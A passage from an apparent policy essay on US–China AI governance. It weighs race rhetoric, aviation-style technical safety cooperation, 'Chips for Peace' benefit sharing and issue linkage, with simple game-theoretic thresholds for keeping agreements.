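In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story of a race for a decisive advantage misrepresents China and could bring about the race it describes. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) makes the same case, arguing that almost all promotion of the stronger race story comes from the West, often from people who profit from it, and that the existing race to artificial general intelligence is mainly among American companies.

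Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how investors and AI companies used the story of a race with China to argue for the policies they wanted. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". The next year, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its suggestions for the American government's AI plan, citing the country in support of every proposal, from building data centres to loosening copyright rules. At a conference in Shanghai that summer, a Chinese participant said that the finished plan's language about a race for dominance had made it harder to argue for safety rules in China.

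Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the resulting argument the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that extra speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which supporters said was necessary to stay ahead of China, though Congress never enacted it. Abiri argues that the Regulation Sacrifice makes sense only if a lead lasts, regulation slows developers substantially, and the speed gained makes the country safer on balance.

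Abiri considers all three assumptions false. Against the first, he notes that the measured gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. This is good evidence against a long lead, though a small gap on a test can hide a larger gap in military abilities. His case that good regulation helps innovation is weaker, because much of the research behind it concerns environmental rules. A carmaker that has to reduce pollution may find a better engine, but this does not show that an AI laboratory would lose nothing by delaying a model for tests.

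The evidence that race rhetoric changes policy is also mixed. According to Transformer, officials under President Biden used the race to justify withholding chips from China, while David Sacks, President Trump's adviser, used it to justify spreading American technology as widely as possible, including to China. Since the same rhetoric can support opposite policies, it cannot by itself explain which one a government adopts, but it may make opposition to either look unpatriotic. The rhetoric also did not prevent talks. In mid-September 2026 Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and within two weeks the two governments announced their AI dialogue.

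An experiment suggests that framing sways the public less than critics of race rhetoric fear. For *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018. All read that experts thought an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read a short article that urged the United States to stay ahead, warned that a race could lead to a catastrophic war, or appealed to common humanity. Only the warning about war clearly changed opinions, reducing support for spending more on military AI. Many respondents wanted both more military AI and more cooperation with China.

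This is weak evidence for presenting AI as a shared danger. The experiment could not measure how hearing about an arms race affects opinion, because all participants read about one first. They were also members of the public surveyed years before ChatGPT, and officials who see secret intelligence may react differently.

It is also unclear whether there is a race. Transformer points out that China's main AI strategy does not mention artificial general intelligence and that the government has not gathered the country's chips into one large project. Rendall and colleagues also think China does not yet seem set on racing to superintelligence. These are reasons to doubt that Beijing has decided to race, but public plans would not reveal a secret military programme or show what China would do if it became convinced that the United States was racing.

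Talk of catastrophe may have another drawback. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that it draws attention and rule-making towards hypothetical systems and away from people already harmed by surveillance and automated weapons. Governments can regulate both kinds of system, but an international body with a small staff would have to choose between them.

### Safety as engineering

Aviation is the usual model for treating AI safety as a technical matter. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets standards that national regulators apply. Investigators study crashes to prevent future ones, not to assign blame. In the United States, pilots can report mistakes to a programme run by NASA, not the regulator, and NASA removes their names before sharing the reports. Airlines cooperate because a crash frightens every airline's passengers and because a report on a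 faulty valve reveals few secrets.

This approach depends less on politicians, because engineers can agree on how to describe a failure without agreeing about Taiwan, and the same specialists can keep meeting when governments change. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that government safety institutes are well suited to this work because they have technical staff, deal with foreign counterparts and can bring others together.

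Rivals have worked together even on technical problems involving weapons. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union tested ways of verifying limits on nuclear tests. In 1988 each side let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site, which helped the two governments complete treaties that had been pending since the 1970s.

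The technical strategy works less well when an accident involves the military. In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing 269 people. The Soviet government secretly recovered the flight recorders and kept them for nine years. The aviation organisation's treaty covers only civil aircraft, so its members had never agreed to explain what their air forces did. A government whose military AI damaged a foreign network would have similar reasons to hide the records.

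Sharing safety knowledge can also be dangerous. Hatz describes Jeffrey Ding's research on American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, which found that sharing more complex technologies required close cooperation and a high degree of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information. A model in Hatz's review suggests that investing in safety can increase the overall risk if it encourages countries to deploy immature systems sooner.

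Given these problems, governments should start modestly rather than give up. They could first share details of failures that are already public, and let an independent office remove anything that would identify a weakness. If those exchanges went well, they could add tests for dangerous skills. Even after the Soviet Union shot down the Korean airliner, it and the aviation organisation's other members kept working together. In 1984 they agreed to amend their treaty to bar states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight.

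There is plenty of common ground on harmless subjects. The University of Cambridge's AI & Geopolitics Project analysed 714 policy documents and found broad agreement on how to approach AI, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Global Cooperation to Make Progress with AI*. It recommends cooperation on farming, education, cybersecurity, environmental monitoring and healthcare. However, similar wording in policy documents is only weak evidence that governments would change what they do. Cybersecurity also fits poorly with the other subjects, because a description of a security hole can help attackers use it as well as help defenders close it.

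### Paying for restraint

Governments could also use issue linkage, offering the benefits of AI in return for restraint. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes such an arrangement, based on Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. Member countries would regulate the most advanced AI at home and share the benefits widely. They would also stop outsiders from undercutting the arrangement, mainly by controlling their access to chips and cloud computing. Benefits could include cheaper access to models, computing power, help with adapting models to local needs, or cash. A member that broke the rules would lose access to advanced AI hardware and software.

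Benefit sharing is now a standard part of the debate. LawAI's *International AI Institutions* lists distributing benefits or access as one of seven models that scholars have proposed for new AI organisations. The main advantage of benefit sharing over the other three strategies is that it can give a country a reason to accept a limit it would otherwise dislike. The others work better when the country already gains from the agreement itself.

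The benefit should be one that the supplier can withdraw. In the repeated game described earlier, a government keeps an agreement if d, the weight it gives to the next round, is at least 0.5. Suppose a member also receives a benefit worth 1 in every round until the others discover that it has cheated. The threshold falls to

d ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 + 1 − 1) = 0.4

If a member can keep the benefit after cheating, the threshold stays at 0.5, because both honest members and cheats receive it. A supplier can cut off a cheat's access to a model on the supplier's computers, but a cheat can keep a copy of the model's weights. O'Keefe warns that a badly designed scheme could let a state leave the agreement and take the shared chips or weights with it, as India kept the benefit of the Canadian reactor it used for its first nuclear device.

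Recipients will see the same feature as a risk. If a hospital system depends on a model that a foreign government can switch off, that government has gained a chokepoint. Poorer countries could well prefer an offer without conditions, which O'Keefe expected China to make. China's new AI organisation now promises members access and training without asking them to limit their own AI.

O'Keefe's plan also assumes that the United States and its allies can keep outsiders away from advanced AI. These countries accounted for more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain in 2024 and still dominate it, but China now releases strong models that anyone can download, and the United States has approved large sales of chips to Chinese companies. Outsiders therefore lose less by refusing to join than they would have in 2024. Hatz also notes the criticism that clubs of advanced countries can divide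 the world into those that have the technology and those that do not.

The conditions for receiving benefits matter as much as the benefits. According to Transformer, Dario Amodei of Anthropic described a harsher bargain in 2024, in which authoritarian countries would get access to AI's economic benefits if they became liberal democracies. No Chinese government would accept that. A requirement to limit who can use a model's biological capabilities would be much less threatening to Beijing. O'Keefe leaves open whether membership should be limited to democracies, but says AI's dangers are likely to cross political systems.

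Linkage has worked in trade when one country could compensate others. Lipson notes that the United States "bought" Japan's entry into the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade by making trade concessions to several European countries. Both sides of that deal concerned trade. Exchanging chips for limits on AI research is harder because commerce officials would have to give something up so that security officials could get what they wanted, and only a president or another powerful leader could make them do it.

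Lipson also uses the term blackmail for threatening a trade restriction that a country does not want for its own sake and will drop in return for payment. A target may doubt such a threat because carrying it out would hurt the country that made it. American chip controls have the opposite problem, because Chinese leaders may think Washington wants the controls for their own sake and would keep them whatever China did. An offer to lift them would be believable only if the United States set out the conditions in advance and kept to them.

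### Matching the strategy to the issue

The strategies suit different parts of AI, and governments can combine some of them. In aviation, the United States backs a technical standard with a commercial penalty. Its regulator rates foreign regulators, and airlines from countries that fall short cannot add flights to the United States. Other strategies interfere with each other. A country that uses safety rules to shut out a competitor's products will make that competitor less willing to share reports of failures.

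| Issue | Most suitable strategy | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Product standards | Market access | Rules that foreign firms can meet |
| Ordinary safety tests and public failures | Technical cooperation | An office that both sides trust with the details |
| Keeping dangerous models from terrorists | Shared danger | Both governments believe the danger is serious |
| Restraint by countries behind the leaders | Linkage | A valuable benefit that the supplier can withdraw |
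| Limits on the largest training runs | Shared danger combined with linkage | Monitoring that does not expose other secrets |
| Military use, and theft of models by rivals | None, beyond simple promises | Better ways to detect violations |

Market access and technical cooperation are the easiest to start because a government can withdraw with little loss if its partner cheats. For the same reason, they are unlikely to restrain a country's most valuable AI. An institution that began with X-ray software could build experienced staff and a record of members' conduct, but its members would still have to make a separate political decision before it dealt with weapons.

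An agreement between the United States and China to limit training runs is not feasible for now. A shared sense of danger could make both want limits, and linkage could make the limits more valuable to the country that was behind. But neither government would be able to see what its rival's chips were doing. According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, the political feasibility of AI agreements "can hinge on their verifiability". Governments that fear a rival gaining a decisive advantage would be especially reluctant to accept a limit without good monitoring in place.

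Military AI is harder still. If a government prefers unlimited competition to mutual restraint, as Russia may, warnings and technical standards will not change its mind, though linkage could in principle. Suppose mutual defection is worth 4 to that government and mutual restraint only 3. An added benefit worth 1.5 in every round would make it prefer mutual restraint. With a d of 0.9, it would keep the agreement if the others detected cheating within two rounds, but would cheat if detection took three. Nobody can yet detect within any fixed time that an army has let software choose its targets, so the other governments could keep providing the benefit without getting restraint in return.
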